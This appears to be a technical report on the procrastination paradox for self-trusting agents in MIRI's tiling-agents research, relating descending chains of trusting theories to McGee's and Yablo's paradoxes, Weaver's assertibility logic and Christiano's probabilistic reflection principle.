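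But Fallenstein argues that the agent is right to hold back. If machines announce their levels, the level has to rise by at least one each time one machine relies on another. A machine that announces a lemma at level 1,585 might be relying on one that announced it at level 1,584, but after at most 1,585 steps back, some machine must have proved the lemma itself. Without the levels, the chain could go back forever, as in the story of the thesis advisors. Fallenstein concludes that any satisfactory solution to the Löbian obstacle needs some quantity that decreases along the chain and reaches zero after finitely many links.

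He expected Yudkowsky to object that endless chains arise only in infinite worlds, which cause many other problems. He answered that PA and ZFC can already formalise reasoning about such worlds, so a solution that fails there is liable to produce a formal contradiction, as PA* does.

The chain D_n does not produce a contradiction, but it lacks the kind of quantity Fallenstein wants. Agent n's distance from the end, c − n, decreases at every link, but c exists only in nonstandard models, so the distance never reaches zero in finitely many steps. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver said that a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since made precise his remark that only nonstandard solutions seemed possible.

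## The procrastination theorem of December 2013

A theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows that every descending trust chain, not only D_n, has a defect similar to Agent 0's false belief. Yudkowsky wrote it up around the time of MIRI's workshop of 14–20 December 2013 and named it the Procrastination Theorem. Let S_0, S_1, S_2, … be theories that contain PA, and suppose that each S_n proves the next one sound by proving the trust schema for S_{n+1}. Then the ordinary natural numbers are not a model of any of these theories. Each theory either has only nonstandard models, as D_n does, or is inconsistent.

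### Turning the button into a formula

The button story can be turned into a proof of the theorem. The proof given here is reconstructed from the story and may differ in detail from the one in Yudkowsky's note.

Agent n reasons in S_n. If S_n proves that some later agent presses the button, agent n does not press it. Otherwise, agent n presses it. This agent is an idealisation, because no real program can finish searching infinitely many proofs and then act on the fact that none of them proves this.

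The rule looks circular. What agent n does depends on what S_n proves about later agents, and what they do depends on what their own theories prove about agents later still. The diagonal lemma takes care of this, since it also works for formulas with an open slot for a number. It provides a formula Press(n) for which PA proves, for all n:

Press(n) ↔ S_n does not prove Later(n),

where Later(n) abbreviates "Press(k) holds for some k > n".

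Press(n) can be a formula of arithmetic only if arithmetic can express "S_n proves φ" as a relation between the number n and the code of φ. Arithmetic can express this relation whenever a program can list the axioms of all the theories.

### The proof

For every n, S_n proves each of these lines:

1. Either Press(n + 1) holds or it does not.
2. If it holds, then so does Later(n), because agent n + 1 comes after agent n.
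3. If it does not hold, then S_{n+1} proves Later(n + 1), by the definition of Press.
4. If S_{n+1} proves Later(n + 1), then Later(n + 1), by the trust schema.
5. If Later(n + 1), then Later(n), because any agent after n + 1 is also after n.
6. So Later(n).

Since S_n proves Later(n), agent n does not press. This is true for every n, so no agent ever presses and every Later(n) is false. Each S_n therefore proves a false sentence, so the standard natural numbers are not a model of S_n.

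Yudkowsky states the theorem as a result about models, but if a program can list the theories, the same proof also shows that they are ω-inconsistent. For any agent m, the proof of Later(m) in S_m is a finite string that PA can check. So PA proves that S_m proves Later(m), and hence that agent m does not press. Since every S_n contains PA, S_n proves "agent k does not press" for each k. But S_n also proves that some agent after n presses, so it is ω-inconsistent. This is stronger than lacking a standard model, since Kreisel's example lacks one but is ω-consistent.

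PA does not trust any of the theories, and what it proves about each individual agent is true. The false sentence comes from line 4, the only line that uses trust.

If the chain is consistent, PA cannot prove that no agent ever presses. If PA could prove that every theory in the chain trusts the next, it could carry out the six lines for all n at once and conclude that no agent ever presses. S_0 would then contain both this conclusion and Later(0), so it would be inconsistent. This also shows why the first chain in the tiling paper failed and why D_n needs its condition about ZFC.

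### How much trust the proof needs

The trust schema covers every sentence of arithmetic, but agent n needs it only for the sentence Later(n + 1). The complexity of this sentence determines how much trust is dangerous.

Suppose that a program lists the theories and that the agents' proof search is unlimited. "S_k proves Later(k)" is Σ1, because it states that a proof exists. Press(k) is the negation of this, so it is Π1. Later(n) states that Press(k) is true for some k > n, so it is Σ2, meaning that it has the form "there is an x such that every y passes a checkable test". So if each theory trusts the next about Σ2 sentences, each proves a false Σ2 sentence.

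Logicians had reached the same boundary from another direction. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, wanted to explain why the theories that mathematicians actually use seem to line up in order of strength, with no infinite descent, although artificial theories need not. They proved that no program can list an endless sequence of theories in which the first is Σ2-sound (every Σ2 sentence it proves is true) and each proves the next Σ2-sound. Their proof has no button in it:

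1. Let DS be the sentence "such a sequence exists", and suppose that DS is true of a sequence T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on.
2. Since T_0 is Σ2-sound, it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y that passes a checkable test". (If it refuted one, it would prove a false Σ2 sentence.)
3. "From T_1 onwards, each theory proves the next Σ2-sound" is a true sentence of this form, because it asserts that for every n there is a certain proof. So T_0 is consistent with it.
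4. T_0 also proves that T_1 is Σ2-sound. Together with the sentence in line 3, this implies DS, with T_1 as the first theory of the sequence.
5. So DS is consistent with basic arithmetic.

Basic arithmetic with DS as an extra axiom can carry out this whole argument, so it proves its own consistency. It is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, so DS is false.

Their result covers theories much weaker than PA. For theories that contain PA, the button argument gives the same result and also identifies a false sentence that each theory proves. It also requires less trust, since one instance per theory is enough.

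### Agents with a time limit

A real agent has to stop searching for proofs eventually. Let agent n check only the proofs whose codes are at most g(n), where g is some ordinary computable function such as 2^(2^n). A finite computation then determines whether an agent presses, so Press(k) is decidable and Later(n) is only Σ1.

The six lines still work, and they now require trust only about Σ1 sentences. So S_n proves Later(n) as before. But it no longer follows that agent n does not press the button, because the proof may be too long for agent n to find. The bounded version of the theorem must therefore also assume that these proofs fit within the limit, at least from some agent onwards.

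The chain D_n meets this assumption. As n grows, the main addition to the proof is a check that the single number n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, and a limit such as 2^(2^n) is more than enough for this once n is large. From some point on, no agent presses, although every theory in the chain proves the false Σ1 sentence that some later agent will.

The assumption fails for other chains. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of Σ1-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ1-sound. Their theories extend a weak arithmetic. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a more general construction, which produces a chain of this type over PA in which every theory is sound.

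Since each of these theories trusts the next about Σ1 sentences, S_n proves Later(n). S_n is sound, so Later(n) is true. Every agent is therefore followed by another that presses the button, so infinitely many agents press it. Each of them presses because its limit is too low for it to find the proof that a later agent will press.

The proofs are so long because of how S_n is constructed. S_n adds one axiom to PA, which states that S_{n+1} is Σ1-sound. S_n includes this axiom only if, roughly, no proof with a code up to n in a certain stronger theory establishes a false Σ1 sentence. This condition is true for every n because the stronger theory is Σ1-sound. But a checkable proof in S_n that uses the axiom has to confirm the condition for that particular n. This requires finding, for each Σ1 sentence that these proofs establish, an actual number that passes the test. The smallest such number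 can be far too large to write down, even when the proof that it exists is short.

The paradox therefore persists under time limits, as D_n shows, but the outcome then depends on how quickly a theory can justify its trust in the next one.

### Earlier chains in logic

MIRI's researchers were looking for endless chains of trust that agents could use. Logicians had studied such chains for decades as curiosities, or as obstacles to ranking theories by strength. Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer, which was in print by 1985.

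Łełyk and Walsh state the theorem in two parts. First, there is a computable sequence of sound theories containing PA in which each theory proves the next consistent. Second, there is no computable sequence of consistent theories containing PA, sound or not, for which PA proves that every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent. Fallenstein derived this second part using Löb's theorem in 2013.

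The first part does not conflict with the procrastination theorem. A theory that proves S_{n+1} consistent can also prove that S_{n+1}'s Π1 theorems are true, because S_{n+1} contains PA, which refutes any false Π1 sentence by a counterexample. Later(n + 1) is not a Π1 sentence under either kind of proof search, so line 4 does not follow. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to the consistency chain W_n, which Christiano and Fallenstein constructed at the December workshop.

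Because the theories here are sound, the button agents also behave well with unlimited search. If S_n proves Later(n), that sentence is true and a later agent presses; otherwise, agent n presses. Some agent therefore presses at or after every step.

Chains with the full trust schema are also older than the tiling paper. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, described a computable sequence of consistent theories, each proving every instance of the schema for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, S_n trusts S_{n+1} as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. D_n is defined in nearly the same way. They add that Visser's theories are not Σ1-sound, and neither is D_n.

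Visser contrasted this descending sequence with the more familiar ascending kind, where one starts from a theory one accepts and repeatedly adds the statement that everything so far is sound. The ascending kind makes explicit what someone who accepts the first theory is already committed to. In the descending kind, each theory presumes that the next is sound, and there is no starting point that would justify these presumptions. Visser called theories in such a hierarchy "thoroughly ungrounded" and wrote the paper as a case study of them.

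The survey *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) sums up the pattern in these results by saying that descending sequences either are complicated to describe or contain unsound theories. MIRI's agents need a sequence that a program can follow. If they also need trust about Σ2 sentences, that sequence must contain unsound theories.

### Sequences that arithmetic cannot define

The proof requires a formula that expresses "S_n proves φ" for variable n. In the comments under *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reader pointed out that the note did not state this assumption. A sequence of theories need not be definable in arithmetic, even if each theory has a computable list of axioms. The reader granted that an AI would need a definable sequence. Fallenstein accepted the correction.

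The reader also doubted that S_0 must contain all the later theories, as Fallenstein had said, if S_0 is not sound. But Fallenstein's proof doesn't assume soundness. It is the same argument that showed that D_0 contains every later D_n, and it needs only that PA can check proofs in the next theory and that each theory has the trust schema for the next. So S_0 contains every theory in the chain, whether or not S_0 is sound. For the button agents, this means that S_0 proves Later(0), Later(1), Later(2) and so on, which is to say that for each n it proves that the button is pressed after step n.

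The reader suggested that there might be an undefinable sequence in which every theory is true of the ordinary numbers. A standard tool of mathematical logic produces such a sequence. Some computable orderings contain infinite descending sequences, none of which arithmetic can define, even with a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences. For each point a in such an ordering, the theory T_a consists of PA and the trust schema for T_b for every point b below a.

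All these theories are sound. Suppose some were not. Arithmetic with a truth predicate can define the set of points whose theories are unsound. If this set had no lowest point, we could define an infinite descending sequence by starting anywhere in it and repeatedly moving to the first listed member that is lower. The ordering was chosen to rule out such sequences, so the set has a lowest point a. Every theory below a is sound, so all the trust axioms of T_a are true. T_a is therefore sound, which contradicts a being in the set.

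For any infinite descending sequence of points, the corresponding theories are all sound, and each proves the full trust schema for the next. So the procrastination theorem is false without the assumption of definability.

This does not help an agent, because a program that chose each successor's theory from this collection would define a descending sequence, and every definable descending sequence is finite. The program would eventually have no lower theory to choose, so its agents would have only finitely many successors, like those that use P_5, P_4, P_3 and so on.

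### Between computable and undefinable

Some sequences are definable in arithmetic although no program can list them. Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov separately asked whether sequences slightly beyond the computable ones could escape Pakhomov and Walsh's result. Łełyk and Walsh answered them in 2025, for every level of trust. A Σ_m formula has m alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is" and then "for every", followed by a checkable test. Łełyk and Walsh considered sequences of Σ_m-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ_m-sound, and one formula defines the axioms of every theory in the sequence. They showed that when m is at least 2, this formula can be Σ_m but not Σ_{m−1}.

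For theories containing PA, the button example shows why the simpler formulas fail. If the definition is Σ_{m−1}, then so is "S_k proves Later(k)". Press(k) is the negation of this sentence, and Later(n) adds an existential quantifier over k, so Later(n) is Σ_m. The theories trust one another about Σ_m sentences, so each of them proves a false one.

The full trust schema covers Σ_m sentences for every m, so it covers Later(n) however complicated the definition of the sequence is. The procrastination theorem therefore applies to every sequence that arithmetic can define. If no program can produce the sequence, however, the argument shows only that the theories lack a standard model. It does not show that they are ω-inconsistent, because "S_m proves Later(m)" may then be a true sentence that S_n cannot prove.

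The exact boundary depends on how the formula describes the theories. It can define their axioms directly or give the code number of a program that lists them. Łełyk and Walsh show that if the formula gives code numbers, and each theory uses it to identify the next, Σ_m definitions fail as well, but Π_m definitions, which begin with "for every" instead, can succeed. The choice makes no difference for computable sequences, since any theory that contains basic arithmetic can prove which theory comes next.

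Finally, one kind of trust is impossible even in undefinable infinite sequences. Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories that extend ACA_0, which can refer to sets of numbers as well as to numbers and proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. A Π¹₁ sentence has the form "for every set X", followed by an arithmetical statement about X. If the theories prove only true Π¹₁ sentences, there is no infinite sequence in which each theory proves that the next proves only true Π¹₁ sentences.

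The proof is nearly the same as the one for Σ2 sentences, except that the sentence DS now begins "there is a set that codes a sequence of theories". Any sequence of theories can be coded as a set of numbers, whether or not a formula defines it, so using an undefinable sequence no longer avoids the theorem. The undefinable chain of sound theories T_a remains possible only because its theories trust one another about arithmetic but not about sets.

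## How McGee's theorem and the procrastination theorem correspond

McGee's theory and a computable chain of trusting theories are both ω-inconsistent, and several authors have linked parts of the two results. Leitgeb showed that McGee's theorem parallels Yablo's paradox about an endless list of sentences. In *Yablo's Paradox*, a post to a logic mailing list, Halbach (2002) grouped both with a theorem of Visser's. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compared Yablo's paradox with the 2013 chain of trust. This report derives the direct translation between McGee's sentence γ and the button, and the later comparisons that name no author.

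### A row of agents for McGee's sentence

The level-0 sentence in McGee's list is γ, and the level-(n + 1) sentence is "the level-n sentence is true". Suppose agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent n presses its button exactly when the level-n sentence is not true. Since γ is equivalent to "for some n, the level-n sentence is not true", it is equivalent to "some agent presses".

McGee's theory S proves γ and also proves, for each level, that the sentence at that level is true. In terms of the agents, S proves that some agent presses the button and also proves, for each agent, that the agent does not press it.

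Under these agents' rule, agent 0 waits if it is true that some agent presses. Agent 1 waits if it is true that agent 0 waits, agent 2 waits if it is true that agent 1 waits, and so on down the row. Only agent 0 considers the whole row. Every other agent considers only the agent just before it, whereas in the button story every agent considers the agents after it.

### The two proofs side by side

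McGee's proof can be rearranged to follow the proof of the procrastination theorem almost line by line.

| Step | McGee's theory S | A chain of theories S_n |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Agent 0 waits exactly when "some agent presses" is true | Agent n waits exactly when S_n proves "an agent after n presses" |
| First case | If agent 0 presses, some agent presses | If agent n + 1 presses, an agent after n presses |
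| Second case | If agent 0 waits, "some agent presses" is true | If agent n + 1 waits, S_{n+1} proves "an agent after n + 1 presses" |
| Trust | So some agent presses | So an agent after n + 1 presses, and that agent is also after n |
| Result | S proves that some agent presses | S_n proves that an agent after n presses |
| Consequence | By repeated necessitation, S proves that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on | By checking one proof for each agent, PA proves that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on |

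The chain takes its trust step from the trust schema. McGee does not assume the corresponding axiom, Tr⌜φ⌝ → φ, and Montague's theorem rules it out as a general principle for a theory with necessitation. But S can prove the one instance it needs:

1. Suppose no agent presses.
2. Then agent n + 1 waits, for every n. By the rule for these agents, "agent n waits" is true for every n.
3. By the generalisation principle, "no agent presses" is true.
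4. By the consistency of truth, "some agent presses" is not true.
5. So if "some agent presses" is true, some agent does press.

### Where the match is only approximate

Of the corresponding steps, necessitation and proof checking are the most alike. Both turn a finished proof into a new theorem. Necessitation yields the theorem that the proved sentence is true, and proof checking yields the theorem that it is provable. McGee also uses necessitation earlier, together with modus ponens for truth, to replace γ with "some agent presses" inside the truth predicate. The button proof doesn't need this step because its rule is stated directly in terms of later presses.

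The consistency of truth corresponds to the trust schema only when combined with the generalisation principle. Consistency alone is too weak to make a chain of theories unsound. In the consistency chain W_n, each theory proves the next one consistent, yet all of them are sound.

The reason is that consistency justifies trusting a theory about a sentence φ only if the theory is also guaranteed to refute φ when φ is false. PA guarantees this for Π1 sentences, since it can check a counterexample. The generalisation principle guarantees it for γ in lines 1 to 3 above. Nothing guarantees it for the sentence "an agent after n + 1 presses", because even if all those agents wait, S_{n+1} may be unable to prove that they all do.

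Adding a generalisation principle for provability would not repair this either. By Weaver's argument against reflective coherence, S_n proves that, for every x, S_{n+1} proves "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S_{n+1}". With the new principle, S_n would prove that S_{n+1} proves its own consistency. S_n can also prove Gödel's second theorem, so it would prove that S_{n+1} is inconsistent. Since S_n trusts S_{n+1}, S_n would then be inconsistent itself. A chain of computable theories therefore has to assume the trust that McGee's theory derives.

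### Yablo's list

To keep every agent looking ahead, we can leave the button rule alone and replace only "S_n proves" with "it is true that". Let P(n) mean that agent n presses, and use the diagonal lemma to obtain:

P(n) ↔ ¬Tr⌜P(k) for some k > n⌝

So agent n presses unless it is true that a later agent presses. If Tr obeys Tarski's clauses, as it does in FS, we can rewrite the right-hand side in three steps:

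1. "No agent after n presses" is true, by the clause for negation.
2. For every k > n, "agent k does not press" is true, by the clause for "all".
3. For every k > n, "agent k presses" is not true, by the clause for negation again.

"Agent n presses" is therefore equivalent to the claim that "agent k presses" is untrue for every k > n. These sentences form the list that Stephen Yablo published in 1993. Suppose one sentence on the list is true. Then all the later ones are untrue. But the next sentence claims only that the ones after it are untrue, and they are, so it is both true and untrue. Hence no sentence on the list is true. But then what each sentence claims is correct, so they are all true, which is also a contradiction.

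Yablo presented the list as a paradox without self-reference, since each sentence is only about later ones. Graham Priest replied in 1997 that constructing the list requires a single formula Y(x) that refers to itself. Both descriptions fit the button agents. No agent's choice depends on itself, but all the agents run the same program, whose definition refers to its own code.

### Ketland's two versions

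Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, showed that whether Yablo's argument ends in a contradiction depends on how we state the principles. He begins without a truth predicate, adding to PA a new predicate and one axiom for each ordinary number n. In terms of the button, the axiom for n is "agent n presses exactly when no later agent does".

Suppose agent 5 presses. Then no later agent does. But if no agent after 6 presses, agent 6 should press, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore proves that agent 5 waits, and the same argument works for every other ordinary number. Since agent 5 waits, the theory also proves that some later agent presses, so it is ω-inconsistent.

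The theory with a separate axiom for each ordinary agent is also consistent. It holds in a nonstandard model of PA where the only agent that presses is agent b, for some nonstandard element b. Every ordinary agent waits, as its axiom requires, because b comes later. The general axiom "for every n, agent n presses exactly when no later agent does" fails in this model, because it also covers agent b + 1, who waits although no later agent presses. No other choice of which agents press would satisfy the general axiom either, since it is inconsistent.

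The same division appears when Ketland adds a truth predicate. The resulting theory is consistent but ω-inconsistent if we assume Tr⌜Y(n)⌝ ↔ Y(n) separately for each ordinary n, and inconsistent if we assume it for all n in one sentence. Ketland's model shows that the separate instances are not enough for a contradiction, contrary to what Otávio Bueno and Mark Colyvan argued in 2003. In his blog post *Yablo's Paradox (2011)*, Ketland traces the error to confusing a general statement with the set of its instances, and credits James Hardy with first noticing the ω-inconsistency in 1995.

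The chain D_n depends on the same distinction. It is consistent only because PA can prove, for each theory in the chain separately, that it trusts the next, but cannot prove the general statement that every theory does.

FS proves the equivalence that defines Yablo's agents, but it proves neither that agent n presses nor that it waits. If the revision sequence starts from the empty set, all the agents press at stage 0, because nothing counts as true yet. At stage 1 it is true that later agents press, so none of them does. At stage 2 they all press again, and so on. Every theorem of FS holds at all finite stages from some point on, and neither "agent n presses" nor "agent n waits" does. Deriving an ω-inconsistency from Yablo's list therefore requires adding some trust to FS, such as Ketland's separate T-sentences. FS is already ω-inconsistent without them, because it proves the trust needed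 for McGee's γ.

In 2010, Barrio used Yablo's list to object that such a theory of truth no longer concerns only the ordinary numbers. Ketland points out that the problem is confined to sentences containing the truth predicate. His theory with separate T-sentences proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. This addresses a worry about false arithmetic, but not Barrio's objection.

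### Yablo's list with provability

Leach-Krouse (2011), in *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, replaced truth in the list with provability in a single theory M, such as PA. He considered three lists:

- Each sentence is equivalent to "M proves none of the later sentences". Every sentence on this list is equivalent to Con(M).
- Each sentence is equivalent to "M refutes all the later sentences". Every sentence on this list is equivalent to ¬Con(M).
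- Each sentence is equivalent to "M proves all the later sentences". M proves every sentence on this list, by Löb's theorem.

The first two lists would be the same for a truth predicate that obeys the negation clause, because a sentence is then untrue exactly when its negation is true. They can differ for provability, because M may neither prove nor refute a sentence.

The second list corresponds to the button story in which all the agents share one theory, M. Suppose each agent presses unless M proves that a later agent will press. Then "no agent after n presses" is equivalent to "for every k > n, M refutes 'no agent after k presses'". Leach-Krouse's theorem then implies that "some agent after n presses" is equivalent to Con(M).

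If M is consistent, it cannot prove that some later agent presses, so every agent presses. Such a proof would also prove that M fails to prove some sentence. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, M would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if M is consistent.

These agents behave like the ZFC agent that Fallenstein and Soares described, which presses because it does not trust its successor. Replacing truth with provability in one theory thus gives ordinary incompleteness and no ω-inconsistency. ω-inconsistency returns when there are many theories and each trusts the next.

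### Many truth predicates instead of one

We can also make the truth side resemble the chain. Visser did this in 1989 with an infinite sequence of truth predicates Tr_0, Tr_1, Tr_2, ..., where each applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates have higher indices. Halbach and Rossi describe the result as Yablo's paradox with a separate truth predicate at each step. Visser proved that the T-sentences for such a hierarchy are already ω-inconsistent, and Leitgeb derived the ω-inconsistency of FS from this theorem.

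*Waterfall Truth Predicates* makes Visser's T-sentences conditional on the 2013 condition about ZFC. The resulting theory proves each sentence of a Yablo list false, from which an outside observer would conclude that each is true. According to the post, the theory is therefore unsound even if it is consistent. A comment on the post proves, assuming ZFC is consistent, that the theory is consistent when the condition is "no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". As with D_n, the proof starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then only finitely many of the truth predicates matter, and we can interpret them over the ordinary numbers one by one, starting from the last.

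This theory also proves a false sentence of arithmetic. The comment's axioms are general: for every m, if the condition holds of m, then Tr_m obeys the T-schema. Now add the assumption that ZFC is consistent. The conditions drop out and leave a general T-schema for the descending predicates, which Halbach and Rossi report to be inconsistent. So without the assumption, the theory proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is the false sentence that D_0 also proves. (The comment leaves open how to restrict formulas that quantify over the numbers of the predicates. This argument uses Halbach and Rossi's restriction, which limits such quantifiers to higher numbers.)

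Halbach covers all these cases by considering an infinite sequence of copies of the standard natural numbers. Each copy has its own truth predicate, and the predicate at position n must apply to exactly the sentences that hold at position n + 1. No such sequence exists, and we can prove this from McGee's, Visser's or Yablo's argument, or from Löb's theorem.

The finite revision stages of FS form a similar row in the opposite direction. That row exists because it has a first stage from which the others can be built, but a row for tiling agents has no first stage.

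The exceptions to the two theorems also correspond. Halbach notes that some more complicated orderings with endless descents allow suitable truth predicates. Kripke remarked in 1975 that one can construct an endless sequence of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next. His construction uses the same kind of orderings as the undefinable chain of sound theories T_a, and it also has a standard model.

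### One theory for endlessly many agents

The comparison so far is between one theory with a truth predicate and many theories with provability predicates. Weaver proposed an intermediate case, in which an infinite sequence of agents all use one theory with a truth-like predicate. He writes □A for "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification. His axioms include modus ponens, the generalisation principle and A → □A, but not □A → A. The logic does not assume the law of excluded middle for formulas that contain □. McGee's theorem does not apply because the theory does not include the principle that assertibility is consistent.

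Agent i may perform an action once it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κ_i times over, written as κ_i copies of □ in front of the goal. Each agent needs one more copy than the next, so κ_i = κ_{i+1} + 1. When agent 1 considers activating agent 2, it knows that agent 2 will act only on a proof with κ_2 copies of □. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, which adds one copy and gives agent 1 the κ_1 copies it needs.

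Like McGee's levels, these criteria apply a truth-like predicate repeatedly to a sentence. Since the κ's decrease by one forever, κ_1 must be larger than every standard natural number. For each standard natural number n, the theory proves that κ_1 is not n, which makes the theory ω-inconsistent. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about the κ's, and suitable standard numbers satisfy those, so these axioms don't lead to false arithmetic statements.

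An endless row of agents can therefore approve one another without believing anything false about arithmetic. However, Weaver's derivation does not depend on what the goal is. If the goal is to press a button, each agent may activate the next forever, and no agent ever presses it. The agents avoid the false belief by acting on something weaker than a proof that the goal will be achieved.

### Which agents each error would mislead

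The chain and FS differ in what their false or troublesome theorems are about. "S_n proves φ" is an arithmetical relation whenever arithmetic can define the chain, so "agent n presses" is arithmetical too, and the chain's false theorem about it is a false statement about numbers. In McGee's row, "agent n presses" contains Tr, which no arithmetical formula can replace. FS has nonstandard models in which every true arithmetical sentence holds. D_n has none, because all its models contain a "proof" that ZFC is inconsistent.

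Whether this matters to an agent depends on its goal G. A D_n agent acts on a proof of b → G, where b is an action. Suppose the world is computable, so a finite check can determine what has happened by any given time and whether the agent performs b. If G is that something never happens, then b → G is a Π1 sentence. D_n is consistent and contains PA, so it proves no false Π1 sentence. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of such a goal for the consistency chain. D_n agents would not be misled about it either, despite their false belief about ZFC. They also would not be misled about a goal with a fixed deadline, because a finite check would expose the error.

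A goal that something eventually happens, with no deadline, is Σ1. D_n does mislead for goals of this kind, as it did with the program that waits for a contradiction in ZFC before pressing the button.

An agent that used FS would not make this mistake, because all of FS's arithmetical theorems are true. It could go wrong only with a goal that mentions truth. Suppose it has to announce at least one untrue sentence and plans to announce γ, then "γ is true", then "'γ is true' is true", and so on. FS proves that this plan succeeds. For each announcement, FS also proves that it is true. Whether the plan succeeds depends on how we interpret truth for such sentences. In the revision sequence that starts from the empty set, at every finite stage some announcement is untrue, but at stage ω all of them count as true.

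But FS cannot replace D_n in a tiling agent, because it does not prove that its own arithmetical theorems are true. If it did, it would prove its own consistency. Each part of FS proves this only for the parts below it, so CT_5 proves that the arithmetical theorems of CT_4 are true, and so on down to CT_0. Every use of FS's truth rules leads back to CT_0 in finitely many steps. This is why the arithmetical theorems of FS are true, and also why any chain of successors built by its agents must end.

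## The same failure with probabilities instead of proofs, 2013 to 2015

The agents discussed so far act on proofs, and Löb's theorem limits how far they can trust proofs in their own theory. In 2013 Paul Christiano tried to get around this limit by replacing truth with probability. He developed the idea at a week-long MIRI workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their theory assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, presented it as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle, but cautioned that nobody had yet shown it removed the obstacle. The theory also turned out to allow the procrastination paradox.

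### Probabilities that describe themselves

The setup adds a symbol Pr to the language of a theory T, such as PA or ZFC. A probability assignment gives each sentence φ of this larger language a number Pr(φ), and Pr⌜φ⌝ is the expression for that number inside the language. A theory is complete if, for each sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. An assignment is *coherent* if it corresponds to a random choice among the complete, consistent theories that contain T, with Pr(φ) as the chance that the chosen theory contains φ. A coherent assignment therefore gives probability 1 to theorems of T and probability 0 to contradictions.

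Coherence alone does not make Pr⌜φ⌝ match Pr(φ). A coherent assignment could give φ probability 1 and give the sentence "Pr⌜φ⌝ = 1" probability 0. To prevent this, we might require that, for all rational numbers a and b, a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if the sentence "a < Pr⌜φ⌝ < b" has probability 1. But *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that no coherent assignment meets this requirement. The diagonal lemma gives a probabilistic liar, a sentence λ equivalent to "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1". If Pr(λ) is below 1, then "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1" has probability 1, and so does λ. If Pr(λ) is 1, then "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1" has probability 1, so Pr(λ) is below 1.

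Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction, which they called the reflection principle:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

The first half of the liar argument still works, so Pr(λ) = 1. The second half fails because the principle does not let us infer that Pr(λ) < 1 from "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1" having probability 1. The assignment therefore gives probability 1 to "Pr⌜λ⌝ < 1", and also to "Pr⌜λ⌝ > 0.9", "Pr⌜λ⌝ > 0.99" and so on. In effect, it treats its probability for λ as less than 1 by an infinitely small amount.

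Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A probability above 30% would make the sentence certainly false, and one below 30% would make it certainly true, so it must have probability exactly 30%. The assignment then gives a 30% chance that the probability it assigns to the sentence is slightly below 30%, and a 70% chance that it is not.

One commenter on the announcement worried that a one-way principle guarantees very little. One of the draft's authors replied that it implies a converse with weaker inequalities: if "a ≤ Pr⌜φ⌝ ≤ b" has any positive probability, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b. The assignment's information about itself can therefore be as precise as we like, but not exact. The author compared this to how programmers avoid relying on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

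### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof must show that some coherent assignment correctly describes itself. For any coherent assignment Q, list every sentence "a < Pr⌜φ⌝ < b" for which Q(φ) lies between a and b. Let F(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that give every sentence on this list probability 1. The members of F(Q) describe Q correctly but may not describe themselves correctly. Q obeys the reflection principle if it belongs to F(Q).

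F(Q) is never empty, because T does not mention the new symbol, so we can take a model of T and interpret Pr as Q. F(Q) is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members. Finally, if Q_1, Q_2, ... approach a limit Q, and assignments chosen from F(Q_1), F(Q_2), ... also approach a limit, then the second limit belongs to F(Q). This last property depends on the strict inequalities, because if Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Q_n(φ) for all large enough n, but this could fail if Q(φ) were equal to a or b.

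By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, these conditions guarantee that some assignment belongs to the set F maps it to. The proof does not show how to find one, and Yudkowsky listed a computable version as still needed.

### The button again

MIRI announced Fallenstein's *Procrastination in probabilistic logic* in 2014, a brief technical report on how the paradox arises in this setting. The argument here is a reconstruction and may differ from Fallenstein's in detail. All the agents share one coherent assignment that obeys the reflection principle. As before, Later(n) means that some agent after agent n presses. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth the probability of Later(n), so agent n presses only if that probability is below 1:

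Press(n) ↔ Pr⌜Later(n)⌝ < 1.

1. Suppose Pr(Later(n)) is below 1.
2. Later(n + 1) implies Later(n), so Pr(Later(n + 1)) is also below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, "Pr⌜Later(n + 1)⌝ < 1" has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to Press(n + 1).
4. Press(n + 1) implies Later(n), so Pr(Later(n)) is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So Later(n) has probability 1 for every n. Agents that act on these probabilities all wait, so nobody presses the button. In the procrastination theorem, each theory had to trust the next. Here the reflection principle, used in line 3, replaces that trust, and all the agents use the same probability assignment.

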